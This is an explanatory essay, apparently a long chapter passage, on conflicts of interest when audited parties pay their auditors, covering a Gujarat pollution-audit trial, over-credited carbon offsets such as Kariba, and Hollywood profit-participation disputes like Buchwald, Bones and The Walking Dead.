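Whether the result carries over to other audits depends on what the auditor measures. Two teams with the same instruments should get roughly the same reading from the same chimney ten days apart. A carbon auditor estimating how much forest would have disappeared without a project has no such reading to match, and neither does an evaluator judging whether an AI model is dangerous. Two honest auditors may disagree there, and a bonus for agreeing with the back-check would reward guessing what the other person will write. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a pool don't require a number to check against, so these reforms may carry over more easily, but nobody in Gujarat tested them without the back-checks.

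### Other auditors, other clients

As far as Duflo and her co-authors knew in 2013, audited parties hired their own auditors in every market. They cite two studies of credit rating agencies, most of which charge the company whose debt they rate. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. Neither comparison is an experiment, but both fit what happened in Gujarat.

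Auditors can lose money by lying, since clients may pay more for a report that others believe. The researchers found some sign of this even in Gujarat, where more accurate auditors charged higher prices, but the incentive wasn't enough to keep audits honest. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. Congress didn't require companies to change auditors at regular intervals, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted this, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

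### After the trial

In 2015 Gujarat's board issued guidelines that require random assignment of auditors and checks on their work, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the trial, adds that the board set auditors' fees in advance. Both organisations have an interest in showing that their work had influence, and new rules don't guarantee honest audits. There seems to be no published measurement of how accurate the reports became under the guidelines, and no repeat of the trial elsewhere.

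Some of the same researchers next tested a way to measure emissions without an auditor. In about 350 plants around Surat, they tried chimney monitors that continuously send readings to the board. IGC's *Building environmental regulation that enables growth* reports no short-term effect on emissions. 3ie (2020) offers two possible reasons. The comparison plants were also installing monitors, though these did not send data to the board, and the board had no legal power to punish plants based on monitor readings.

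In August 2025 India's environment ministry extended part of the idea to the whole country. Its Environment Audit Rules create a register of certified private auditors and provide for assigning them at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. When an authority asks, the auditors will also calculate how much a violator owes in compensation, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle lists the auditors' independence and the funding of routine compliance among the open questions. Even an auditor assigned at random still has a reason to make up readings if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling.

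## Carbon credits

A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air or removed from it. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. Credits are harder to check than emissions from a chimney because their number depends on what would have happened if nobody had paid. In a forest project, the seller, usually called the project developer, can show how much forest is still standing, but nobody can measure how much would be standing without the payment.

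The baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the project. If it is too pessimistic, the developer is over-credited, meaning it gets credits for savings that never happened. The developer owes its buyers real tonnes of savings, and for many years it took part in nearly every decision about how many it had delivered.

### How a developer makes a credit

A typical forest project has gone through these steps:

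1. The developer picks a method from a list approved by a registry, the organisation that writes the rules and keeps the accounts. Verra, the largest registry, had at least four methods for projects that prevent deforestation.
2. It estimates the baseline. Usually it chooses a "reference area" that it considers similar to its own forest, measures past clearing there, and uses a model to project the clearing forward.
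3. It protects the forest and measures the loss on its own site from satellite images.
4. It hires an auditor from the registry's approved list and negotiates the fee. The auditor checks the plan at the start and the results later.
5. The registry's staff review the audit and issue the credits. The registry's income from fees rises with the number of credits.

The registry makes the rule, one of the five decisions behind any self-assessed bill, but the developer chooses among several versions of it. The developer also sets the base, measures the result and argues the classification, which is whether the project needed the money from credits.

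A tax office has a reason to challenge a taxpayer who declares too little, but hardly anyone in the carbon market has a reason to challenge a developer who claims too many credits. Cynthia Giles, a former senior official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Mongabay, in *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), that developers, auditors, registries and buyers all benefit when there are more credits. A buyer who only wants to announce that it has offset its emissions has little reason to ask whether the tonne of carbon behind a cheap credit was really avoided or removed. The people harmed by the extra warming have no contract with any of these parties.

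### A small change in the assumed rate

For a forest, the yearly number of credits is roughly

credits = area × (assumed loss rate − observed loss rate) × tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare

Suppose a project covers 100,000 hectares, clearing a hectare releases 400 tonnes, and the forest actually loses 0.2% of its area a year. The number of credits then depends only on how much forest the developer assumes would have been lost without the project.

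| Assumed loss without the project | Forest saved per year, on paper | Credits per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 hectares | 0 |
| 0.3% | 100 hectares | 40,000 |
| 0.4% | 200 hectares | 80,000 |
| 0.6% | 400 hectares | 160,000 |
| 1.15% | 950 hectares | 380,000 |

Raising the assumed rate by half, from 0.4% to 0.6%, doubles the credits, because the developer sells the difference between the assumed rate and the actual rate of 0.2%. Even if the project has no effect and the rate would have been 0.2% without it, overstating the assumed rate by a tenth of a percentage point produces 40,000 credits a year, worth $160,000 at $4 each.

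The bottom row is realistic. In a sample of 17 projects in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026), developers' certified reports put the typical saving at 0.95% of the forest a year, while independent estimates put it at 0.18%. In the example, those rates would yield 380,000 and 72,000 credits a year.

### Wind farms that needed no help

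For a wind farm, the baseline depends on whether somebody would have built it without the credits. If so, the credits represent no reduction in emissions. The trade calls a project "additional" if it would not have gone ahead without the credits.

The Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme set up under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the world's largest offset programme, tested projects by their expected profit. The developer of a wind farm estimated the farm's return on investment with and without money from credits, and the farm qualified if only the return with credits exceeded a benchmark. With a benchmark of 12%, a farm with an expected return of 11% without credits and 13% with them would qualify, but one with an expected return of 12.5% without them would not. The developer could make the second farm qualify by forecasting slightly less wind or a higher building cost, and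 the scheme's officials couldn't verify the figures.

Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2021), in *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, tested whether Indian wind farms needed carbon credits without having to know any farm's true profit. In 2011 a developer completed a 91.8-megawatt farm with credits at Jangi, in Gujarat. The same year, another developer finished a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits ten miles away at Surajbari. Besides being much smaller, the Surajbari farm was on a less windy site, with about 5% less expected power per megawatt, and was 3 miles further from the nearest substation. If it was worth building without credits, the Jangi farm was too.

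Calel and colleagues applied the same comparison to 1,350 farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 472 had registered for credits. For 265 of the registered farms, they found a farm built without credits in the same state and year that was smaller, less windy and further from the grid. Those 265 farms accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. This is a minimum for the share of credits that went to farms that would have been built anyway, because some registered farms without such a match may not have needed credits either. They estimate that a lottery would have wasted fewer credits than the board's reviews did.

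The main doubt is whether the farms with credits faced obstacles that wind speeds and distances don't show, such as trouble getting a loan. The results barely changed when the researchers cut those farms' estimated output and raised their connection costs by as much as 20%. In theory, the other farms with credits could have saved more emissions than they were paid for, but they would have had to save 2.12 tonnes for every credit to make up for the 265 farms.

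Chinese factories in the same scheme did even worse. *Paying to pollute* (Chen, Ryan and Xu, VoxDev, 2025) compares manufacturers that sold credits with similar firms that did not. The sellers had projected that their emissions would fall by 20%, but they rose by 49% over four years. A credit can still have value if a growing factory emits less than it would have with its old equipment, but these firms' emissions per unit of output stayed flat, so there is little sign of cleaner production. The researchers' model attributes 70% of the rise to selection, because fast-growing firms were more likely to apply and to win approval, and the rest to firms that used their efficiency gains to expand.

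### Forests and their lookalikes

An outsider can check a developer's forecast by waiting to see what happens to similar forests that have no project. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) does this for 27 Verra projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. It compares each site with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of unprotected areas whose earlier clearing closely matched the site's own. If the site then lost less forest than the blend, the difference is an estimate of what the project achieved.

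After West and colleagues dropped sites with poor matches, 26 remained, and only six showed evidence that the project had reduced deforestation. Eighteen projects had published enough data to compare the results with their credits. Their developers had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the synthetic controls supported 5.5 million, or 6%. The projects in Peru did best. Their developers had assumed an average loss of 3,661 hectares a year without the projects. West and colleagues estimated that the projects saved 686 or 1,269 hectares a year, depending on how they chose the comparison areas.

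They can't show how much of the gap was deliberate. A developer may have extrapolated from an alarming period that was already over, and had no occasion to correct the baseline because baselines normally stayed fixed for ten years. It may also have inflated the baseline to sell more credits. The registry's accounts look the same in either case.

The industry didn't accept the result. Verra says others have discredited it, and *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023) disputed it. Researchers tested two of the industry's objections in 2026.

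Swinfield and colleagues compared clearing on a public satellite map with clearing in developers' reports for 36 project sites. The public map showed more, with a median of 0.26% of the forest a year against 0.17% in the reports. These results count against the objection that the public maps outsiders use detect less clearing than developers' own images. If the maps missed clearing in the comparison areas, projects would look less useful than they were. Swinfield and colleagues couldn't repeat the check in the reference areas, because developers hadn't reported the rates there.

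The other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that local people may know of a threat that no map shows, such as a land dispute, and developers may have put projects in those places for that reason. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong such a hidden threat would have to be. Across 23 projects, developers had claimed 3.9 times as much saved forest as the researchers estimated, though five projects had claimed less than they achieved. A hidden threat as strong as travel time to the nearest town, by far the strongest influence the researchers could measure, would bring five more projects into line with their claims. One three times as strong would still leave six projects overstated. Hidden threats may well explain the excess claims of a few projects, but they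 can't explain the total.

Swinfield and colleagues also pooled six evaluations covering 44 projects. The developers had claimed to save 10.7 times as much forest as the evaluations supported, with a plausible range from 5.4 to 26.5. Without the nine biggest issuers, the figure was about 4. The pooled results are still more favorable to the projects than those in West's paper. Of the 44 projects, 36 lost less forest than their comparison areas, though the difference was statistically clear for only 12.

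These papers confirm one another less strongly than their number suggests, because West and Guizar-Coutiño both co-authored the pooled study, which includes their own evaluations. Still, the errors are mostly in one direction. The pooled study found that 32 projects had received too many credits by a statistically significant margin, while three had clearly or probably received too few.

The developers' choice of reference area explains part of the overestimate. One Peruvian project, number 958 in the registry, used a reference area right next door that was easier to reach, and people clear the forest they can reach. The study measured remoteness by travel time to the nearest health facility, which averaged about 14 hours in the reference area and more than 25 hours inside the project. Across the sample of 17 projects, using the developers' reference areas raised the estimated saving from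 0.20% to 0.64% of the forest a year. The forecasting models seem to have added even more, though Swinfield and colleagues stress that the split between the two effects is uncertain. They also found that for most projects a different approved method, or the same one with other settings, could have given a more credible baseline.

### Across project types

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received about a fifth of all the credits ever issued. It estimates that less than 16% of those credits represented real emission reductions.

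| Project type | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial waste gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Changing how people manage and log forests | Not distinguishable from zero |

The 25% figure for forests is higher than West's 6% and close to what Guizar-Coutiño's group found. It varies a lot with the mix of projects, because a few very large ones can dominate the total. In Guizar-Coutiño's sample, two projects accounted for about half of all the claims.

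HFC-23 destruction performs best in the table, but it also had a scandal. The gas is a by-product of making a refrigerant, and it warms the planet so strongly that credits for destroying it became worth far more than the refrigerant. Calel and colleagues recount earlier research showing that Chinese and Russian factories increased production just to make more of the waste gas and be paid to destroy it. Auditors could have measured every kilogram correctly and still approved credits for gas that was produced only to earn them.

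### Kariba

Academics and registries can argue for years about a baseline that nobody can observe. The registry for Kariba, a forest project in Zimbabwe, agreed that the project had received too many credits, but the excess credits were still not recovered.

The Kariba project used a Verra method in which the developer predicted how fast people would clear a reference area and received credits based on that prediction. At intervals, the developer had to compare the prediction with actual clearing, and any excess credits came off its later ones. Verra suspended the project in October 2023, after an article in The New Yorker made serious allegations about it. Two years later, Verra finished checking the carbon accounts and announced that the reference area had lost far less forest than predicted. Of the 26.8 million credits that Kariba had received for sale, 15.2 million were excess, and buyers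 had already used 10.3 million of the excess credits.

By then there were no later credits to deduct from, because the developer, Carbon Green Investments, had withdrawn Kariba from the registry in 2024. Verra asked the company to buy replacement credits from other projects and cancel them, and it invited the holders of the 4.9 million unused excess credits to give them up. The excess credits that had already been used stay valid in the registry.

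Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025), in *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting*, estimate that replacing the used credits would cost about $37 million, even at $3.60 each, the going price of the lowest-rated forest credits. Verra had less than $24 million in net assets at the start of 2025. Badgley, Allen and Chay point out that any developer in this position has a reason to leave. The deterrence formula for taxpayers assumes that an obligor who is caught at least repays. If a developer can leave without repaying, overstating its credits is profitable even when discovery is certain.

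This can happen without anyone cheating. South Pole, the trading firm that helped bring Kariba's credits to market, maintains in its *Response to Verra's final update on its Section 6 review* (2026) that it applied the method correctly and that the withdrawal cancelled the method's built-in correction. South Pole gave up the 2.5 million credits it held. NewsDay's *Kariba carbon credits dispute escalates* reports that the developer contests the finding and complains that Verra gave too little detail. That complaint has some merit, because Verra didn't release its calculations. REDD-Monitor's *The Kariba REDD project reveals a "deep structural flaw"* reports that a leaked South Pole estimate put the excess at 27 million credits, about as many as the project ever had for sale.

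In mid-2026 Verra published a second review, which covered trophy hunting, money and the sharing of benefits with local people. Verra had asked the project's original auditors to reassess their own work. They could not identify any breach of the rules, but they had only the evidence from their old audits because the developer's withdrawal kept them from gathering more. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that the project complied.

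### The auditors who signed

Auditors approved all of these projects. *Third-Party Auditing Cannot Guarantee Carbon Offset Credibility* (2025), by Giles and the law professor Cary Coglianese, examines 95 Verra projects that earlier research or reporting had shown to be heavily over-credited. The projects protected forests, changed how farmers grow rice or handed out cookstoves. Giles and Coglianese checked whether a few bad auditors had let them all through, and found that 21 of the 33 auditors then approved by Verra (64%) had worked on at least one of them, in 305 audits altogether. They take this as a sign that the problem is a system in which developers choose and pay their auditors.

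Verra replied that, out of 2,485 projects, Giles and Coglianese had picked 95 they already knew to be overstated. It said that only four auditors were responsible for most of the faulty validations. It defended the payment system as normal in financial audits, food safety and environmental certification, and asked who else would pay. Verra said that oversight is what matters, noting that its staff review every audit before it issues credits and that it had suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects.

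Giles and Coglianese answered Verra and the auditors' trade association in statements that REDD-Monitor republished in *Caveat emptor*. They wrote that they had never presented the sample as representative and had chosen the worst cases to see how many auditors had approved them. They added that Verra had not disputed that auditors have a conflict of interest when their clients pay them, and had not mentioned its own conflict, which arises because its fees depend on the number of credits.

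Verra is right that the 64% is not a failure rate. The 95 projects are 3.8% of Verra's total, and if they were scattered among auditors at random, an auditor with 27 projects would have about a 65% chance of having approved at least one. The finding is therefore consistent with a market in which no auditor is much worse than another, which is what Giles and Coglianese set out to test. It can't show whether the auditors would have done better if someone else had paid them.

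Verra's point about the four auditors is weak for a similar reason. A few firms do most of the auditing in this market. Ten auditors accounted for about 99% of recent verifications under the United Nations scheme, according to ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026). Because large firms audit most projects, they will also have audited most of the bad ones. Verra would have to show that the four approved more than their share of bad projects, and its reply doesn't give those numbers.

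One alternative to developers paying their auditors is a central pool, like the one in Gujarat's trial. Verra reasonably objects that carbon projects differ too much for a standard fee. But a registry could vary the fee with the size of the job and still not let the developer choose the auditor.

The three kinds of project failed in different ways. In the rice projects, auditors seem to have done poor work, and Verra punished them. The cookstove projects belonged to C-Quest Capital, whose former chief executive faces criminal charges over alleged fraud, so the auditors may have been deceived. In the forest projects, many of the excess credits came from reference areas and models that the approved methods allowed, so an honest auditor checking those projects against the rules could have passed them. The trade association likewise argued that the integrity of credits "remains the responsibility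 of the program operator", meaning the registry. That is reasonable, though buyers have been told for years that auditors guarantee the credits.

Independence matters most where the rules leave room for judgment, and carbon credit rules leave a lot. Giles told Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgments in a single audit. If 100 such judgments each raised the total by 1% and the effects multiplied, the developer would end up with about 2.7 times as many credits, even if nobody lied. Nobody has measured the actual bias in carbon audits.

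### Taking decisions away from the seller

Verra's new forest method, VM0048, released in 2023, changes who sets the baseline. The developer no longer picks a reference area or a model for the whole region. Instead, data providers with no stake in the number of credits calculate the average rate of clearing across an entire jurisdiction, such as a province, over the previous five or six years. Projects in the jurisdiction base their baselines on that rate. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement. It is too early to see results, since no project had completed registration under the method when Verra answered its critics in 2025.

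The developer still decides whether and when to join. Suppose two provinces of a million hectares have each been losing 0.5% a year. In one, a new police force is about to halve the losses. Developers there could claim 2,500 saved hectares a year without doing anything, which at 400 tonnes a hectare is a million credits. In the other, clearing is about to speed up, so a good project could earn nothing and developers would stay away. Too many credits would be issued even though the baselines were right on average. Actual clearing has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. VM0048 also lets individual projects use a forecasting model to place the risk within the jurisdiction, which brings back some of the old problem.

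Swinfield and colleagues would go further and compare each project with similar forests after the fact, as the evaluators do. Developers wouldn't wait longer for their credits, because they already have to measure their own site before receiving any. But they couldn't tell investors in advance how many credits to expect, and they would receive far fewer, so prices would have to rise.

Another reform makes auditors' records public. In 2026 Verra published results for the project reviews it had closed in 2025, with success rates for each auditor by method and type of project. The results summarise private scorecards, which also draw on observed audits, sanctions and reports from accreditation bodies. Verra says the results will help developers to choose an auditor. Letting developers choose their auditors is what creates the conflict of interest, so this is an odd way to discipline auditors,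 though one with a bad public record may lose clients who fear delays. The scores also measure how audits fared with Verra's own reviewers, so an auditor can get a perfect score using a method that overstates savings.

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, or ICVCM, sets a quality standard that registries can apply to meet. Its July 2026 report comes from a working group that included Verra, several auditors and several developers, and the views are the group's, not the Council's. It states plainly that developers usually hire and pay their auditors and that this worries some people. In its section on conflicts of interest, the group recommends that registries

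- ban firms from advising and auditing the same client, including through affiliates;
- have auditors collect much of their fee before the outcome is known, and declare that no part of it depends on a favourable opinion;
- limit how often the same firm, and the same individual, can audit a project or developer.

Elsewhere, it recommends that developers should not be able to switch auditors while findings from the last audit are unresolved.

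These rules limit the developer's choice of auditor but don't remove it, and a limit on consecutive audits didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest. The group discussed having registries hire and pay auditors directly, but recorded the idea as an observation that "was not advanced as a recommendation". Its members gave sensible reasons: a registry might use the power selectively, a fixed fee might be too low for complicated audits, and a new payer can have conflicts of its own, as a registry does when it earns more by issuing more credits. The section also mentions having a neutral third party control the payment of fees, which would avoid that last problem, but the group took the idea no further. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) had already proposed that someone other than the developer assign the auditor, for instance at random from a qualified pool.

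The working group was bolder about what should follow a mistake. It recommends that auditors share responsibility for severe over-crediting, which could include compensating for some of the excess credits, but it exempts excess caused by the calculation method itself. If South Pole is right that everyone followed the method at Kariba, the auditors there would not have to compensate for any of the excess under this proposal.

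## Shares of film profits

Auditors of a forest project have to judge a forecast, but most figures in a film's accounts are payments that somebody made. Even so, a writer who owns a share of the profits can receive nothing from a hit, because the contract may define profit in a way that leaves a successful film with none. The studio normally drafts that contract, and no statute fixes the terms, as one does for some songwriters' royalties.

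### From receipts to profit

Gross receipts are the money that reaches the studio after cinemas have kept their part of the ticket price. Net profit is what remains after the contract's deductions:

net profit = gross receipts − distribution fee − distribution expenses − production cost − overhead − interest

The studio charges a distribution fee for selling the film. The fee is a percentage of receipts, so it grows with the film's success whether or not the selling costs more. The studio charges separately for distribution expenses, such as advertising and copies, often with a surcharge. Production cost includes any share of gross receipts that the studio has promised to a star. Overhead is a percentage added to production cost for the studio's offices and staff. The studio also charges interest on whatever the film hasn't yet earned back.

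Suppose a film costs $40 million to shoot and brings the studio $150 million. The contract sets a distribution fee of one third, a 10% surcharge on distribution expenses and 15% overhead. The star and the director share 10% of gross receipts.

| Item | Amount | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gross receipts | $150m | $150m |
| Distribution fee | −$50m | $100m |
| Advertising and copies | −$40m | $60m |
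| Surcharge on those | −$4m | $56m |
| Shooting the film | −$40m | $16m |
| Star's and director's shares | −$15m | $1m |
| Overhead, 15% of the last two items | −$8.25m | −$7.25m |
| Interest | −$6m | −$13.25m |

The film took in almost four times what it cost to shoot, yet a writer with 20% of the net profit gets nothing. The studio paid $95 million for the shoot, the advertising and the two gross shares, which left it with $55 million. The film shows a loss because the studio also charged it $68.25 million in fees, surcharges, overhead and interest. Some of that covers real costs, such as sales offices and loans, but the percentages the studio charges don't depend on what the offices cost.

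Another $13.25 million in revenue wouldn't bring the writer's account to zero, because about 45 cents of each extra dollar goes to the distribution fee, the gross shares and the overhead on those shares. The film would need to earn about $24 million more, even if advertising and interest stopped growing. Anyone promised a share of a company's profits, including an AI company's, depends on a similar definition of profit.

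### Coming to America

In 1983 the humorist Art Buchwald sold Paramount a two-page outline for a film. Five years later the studio released *Coming to America*, which credited the story to its star, Eddie Murphy. Buchwald and his producing partner, Alain Bernheim, sued. Judge Harvey Schneider ruled that the film was based on Buchwald's work and that the two men's 1983 contract therefore entitled them to between 19% and 40% of its net profits, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

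By then the film had earned more than $300 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Pay Buchwald, Studio Told* reports that Buchwald's lawyer expected $5 million to $10 million, while Paramount put its liability at $250,000, a figure in the contract. Paramount's accounts showed a loss of $18.0 million. The plaintiffs instead calculated a profit of $39.8 million, on which the contractual share would have been at least $7.6 million.

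In December 1990 Judge Schneider found seven provisions of Paramount's formula unconscionable, meaning too one-sided to enforce. One problem was that Paramount had charged 15% for its own overhead and another 15% for the overhead of Murphy's production company, which Schneider called "charging overhead on overhead". If one charge is added on top of the other, $10 million of spending becomes $13.2 million in the accounts. He also criticised the advertising overhead and some of the interest, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

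According to Quimbee's case summary, *Buchwald v. Paramount Pictures Corp*, Buchwald said he had accepted a standard form as offered, while Paramount said he had negotiated freely. Paramount complained that the ruling let the plaintiffs "unilaterally rewrite their contracts to suit themselves".

After Schneider accepted the plaintiffs' argument against the formula, he based the payment on the fair market value of the two men's work. In March 1992 he awarded Buchwald $150,000 and Bernheim $750,000, together about 15% of their claim. They had asked for $6.2 million, and Paramount had proposed $265,000, according to USA Today's *Decisionline* (1992).

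Paramount appealed, and the parties settled in 1995, seven years after the suit began. The Los Angeles Times' *Buchwald, Paramount Settle Film Dispute* gives the sum as $825,000, while Deseret News' *Paramount Settles With Buchwald Over America* puts it at more than $1 million. Under the settlement, the judgment against Paramount was thrown out. *Under the Spotlight* (2018), an undergraduate thesis on the case, says it set a precedent that accounting formulas can be unconscionable. That seems too strong, because a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and this one no longer stood. The case's main effect was probably to show outsiders how the accounts worked.

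### Selling to yourself

Buchwald's case was about deductions, but the larger disputes in television have been about receipts, because a studio often sells a show to a network in the same corporate group. US federal rules prevented this from 1970 to 1995 by barring the big networks from owning the prime-time shows they broadcast.

Suppose a studio owes 20% of a show's profits to its creators, and its sister network would pay an outside seller $5 million an episode. If the network pays the studio $3 million instead, the corporate group is no poorer, but the studio's profit falls by $2 million per episode and the creators lose $400,000 per episode, or $40 million over 100 episodes. Unlike oil from a single field, a show has no going price to compare the fee with.

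*The Application of the Sales Comparison Affiliate Transaction Provision* (Nessim and Cherlow, 2021), by two lawyers who have represented creators in these cases, traces how contracts responded. At first, some studios promised to charge their affiliates fair market value. That led to expensive lawsuits with rival experts, so studios switched to a narrower promise that affiliates would pay about what they paid outsiders for comparable programmes. For a show's first broadcast, many contracts instead used an imputed licence fee, an agreed sum that the studio enters in the accounts whether or not anyone pays it.

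Even when a studio sells to an outsider, it can reduce what it owes by selling films together and choosing how to divide the price. Suppose it sells a hit worth $90 million and a flop worth $10 million for $100 million. If it splits the price evenly, the hit is credited with $40 million less than it is worth, and creators with a 20% share of the hit lose $8 million. Nessim and Cherlow note that studios have this incentive whenever they sell shows in bulk. According to Katten's *Profit Participation Practices Should Be Reviewed*, the producer Alan Ladd Jr. fought Warner Bros. over its accounting for films sold in packages, in a case the California Court of Appeal decided in 2010.

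A dispute over the crime series *Bones* tested the promise about comparable prices. In 2015 the show's two stars, an executive producer and the novelist whose books inspired it sued Fox, arguing that its studio had licensed the show too cheaply to Fox's network, to its foreign channels and to Hulu, a streaming service in which Fox owned 30%. In 2019 the arbitrator, Peter Lichtman, agreed on all three. He found that the broadcast rights would have earned almost $114 million more on the open market, giving the four another $15.5 million, and that the Hulu deal had cost them a further $10 million. He also wrote that he was convinced Fox's witnesses had committed perjury, according to TheWrap's *Fox Slapped With $179 Million Judgment in Battle Over 'Bones' Profits*.

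The arbitrator awarded $179 million, of which $128 million was punitive damages. Three months later a Los Angeles judge struck out the punitive damages, leaving about $50 million for the underpayment, interest and legal fees, as the Associated Press' *Judge tosses $128M damages in 'Bones' profit dispute* reports. Fox had argued that the contract barred punitive damages and that the arbitrator had therefore exceeded his powers, according to Disputing's *LA Court Overturns Arbitrator's Punitive Damages Award Against Fox Entertainment*. Fox later settled.

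The punitive damages were about 2.6 times the rest of the award. Under the deterrence formula, a fine that size makes underpaying unprofitable once the chance of losing reaches 28%. Without the fine, and leaving aside interest and legal fees, the chance would have to reach 100%. The Fox contract that Nessim and Cherlow quote includes a waiver of "punitive relief", so the party that owed the money had also written a limit on its own penalty.

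### The Walking Dead

AMC both made and broadcast *The Walking Dead*, which AMC Networks (2021) calls the highest-rated series in cable history. AMC credited the show's accounts with an imputed licence fee instead of a real one. It calculated this fee as a percentage of the production budget, so a larger audience did not raise it.

Robert Kirkman, who created the comic books, and two other producers challenged this in 2017. They were owed a percentage of "modified adjusted gross receipts", which despite the name is a sum left after expenses. AMC hadn't written the definition when they signed, and their contracts left it for later. In July 2020 a California judge ruled that this wording gave AMC the sole right to define the term, except where a producer had negotiated something specific, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Kirkman v. AMC Film Holdings LLC* (2020). He also held it against the producers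 that they had waited at least a year to object while still accepting payments. They lost on all seven questions before the court.

Frank Darabont, who developed the series for television, did much better under a separate contract. He claimed more than $280 million, and in December 2020 a New York judge left most of the dispute for a jury, according to Lowe & Associates. AMC settled the following summer for $200 million and a share of some future streaming revenue. It had already set aside $57 million of the $200 million as ordinary profit payments, so the dispute cost it $143 million.

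Kirkman's group then relied on a most-favoured-nation clause in their contracts, which entitled them to any better profit terms that AMC gave another participant in the show. The 2020 ruling had treated the clause as evidence that they accepted AMC's definition. After Darabont's settlement, they sued again, joined by two more producers, and AMC settled for $120 million in September 2026, less than two months before the trial. AMC Global Media's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows that $35 million of this is an advance on future profit shares, so the new money is $85 million. Neither settlement proves that AMC miscalculated. Another producer, Dave Erickson, still has an open suit over the spin-off *Fear the Walking Dead*, according to The Beat's *AMC settles WALKING DEAD lawsuit from Robert Kirkman* (2026).

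### What the studios say

Studios' main legal defence is that participants agreed to the formula. This is fairly strong in Kirkman's case, because he and his colleagues had experienced entertainment lawyers who could have insisted on a definition. Buchwald had a better complaint, because his contract was a standard form. Another defence is economic: if contracts defined profit more generously, studios would offer smaller percentages or lower salaries, and participants might end up with the same pay.

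That works only if participants know what a share is worth. Murphy did, and he called net shares "monkey points" and had stopped accepting them by 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Murphy Movie Made Millions But Stayed in Red, Studio Ledgers Say*. In *Garrison v. Warner Bros*, a class action against the studios, the plaintiffs alleged that studios used net profits to persuade less established people to take lower fees. This is only an allegation, but newcomers are plainly the people least able to judge what a net share is worth.

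The other defence is that hits pay for failures. Suppose a studio spends $80 million on each of ten films. Two bring in $250 million each and eight bring in $45 million each, so the studio makes $60 million overall. If it owed 20% of the profit on each film separately, it would pay $68 million on the two hits, recover nothing on the eight flops and lose $8 million. This problem justifies giving participants a smaller share. A 5% share would cost the studio $17 million, and everyone could see what it was worth. Charging overhead on overhead also reduces the payment, but it makes one studio's offer very hard to compare with another's.

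### How participants protect themselves

People with enough bargaining power take a share of gross receipts. John Landis, the director of *Coming to America*, got $600,000 and 10% of the gross. In the damages phase of Buchwald's case, experts testified that the industry treats 1% of gross as worth 2% of net, according to Quimbee's *Buchwald v. Paramount Pictures Corporation*. For the invented film above, 1% of gross is $1.5 million and any percentage of net is worth nothing. The studio deducts gross shares before calculating net profit, which reduces the net profit left for others. Gross shares also don't protect anyone from a cheap sale to a sister company, because it shrinks the gross too.

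Many contracts also let participants audit the books. *AMC's Motion for Summary Judgment Denied* (2020), an account by Darabont's lawyers at Kinsella Weitzman, describes an audit of AMC that led to a second lawsuit in 2018. His side claimed the audit had found tens of millions of dollars in further underpayments. An audit can show that a studio broke its formula, but it helps little if the studio followed a formula that was unfavorable to the participant.

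Creators who are paid a fixed sum up front don't have to rely on the studio's accounts. Netflix and Amazon, which mostly show their programmes on their own services, have largely bought out creators in this way. Like Townsend's fixed payment, a buyout leaves the creator nothing to verify, but it also gives them no share in the profits of a hit.

Unions have won minimum pay and residuals, which are payments for reusing a work. Since 2008 their contracts have had a stronger test for sales between related companies than most individual deals have. The studio must value such a sale at what its affiliate pays outsiders for comparable shows. If the affiliate buys none from outsiders, the studio uses what outsiders pay it, and failing that, what unrelated companies pay each other, so the test still applies to a group that trades only with itself.

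Streaming removed much of the evidence of what a show earns, because a show that never leaves its owner's service has no outside buyer and often no public audience figures. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a bonus for any show or film that at least 20% of a service's US subscribers watch in its first 90 days. The bonus was 50% of the fixed residual, or $16,145 for a one-hour episode. Services also agreed to give the union their total streaming hours in confidence, according to GameSpot's *Everything Hollywood Writers Got In Their New Contract*. The actors won a similar bonus that year. Viewer numbers are much harder to reduce through definitions than profits are, but the service still does the counting, and a show that reaches 19.9% earns no bonus.

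The writers' 2026 contract, which runs to May 2030, raises the bonus to 75% of the residual for releases after 1 January 2027. On the 2023 figures, the bonus for the same episode would be about $24,200. The union's summary, WGA (2026), lists several changes that make checking easier. The major studios must report foreign receipts separately from domestic ones, and subscription streaming separately from rentals and pay television. The contract also funds joint audits of residuals by the three Hollywood guilds.

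Actors and directors ratified four-year contracts in June 2026. In SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the union's president, Sean Astin, named data transparency among the subjects of the actors' deal.

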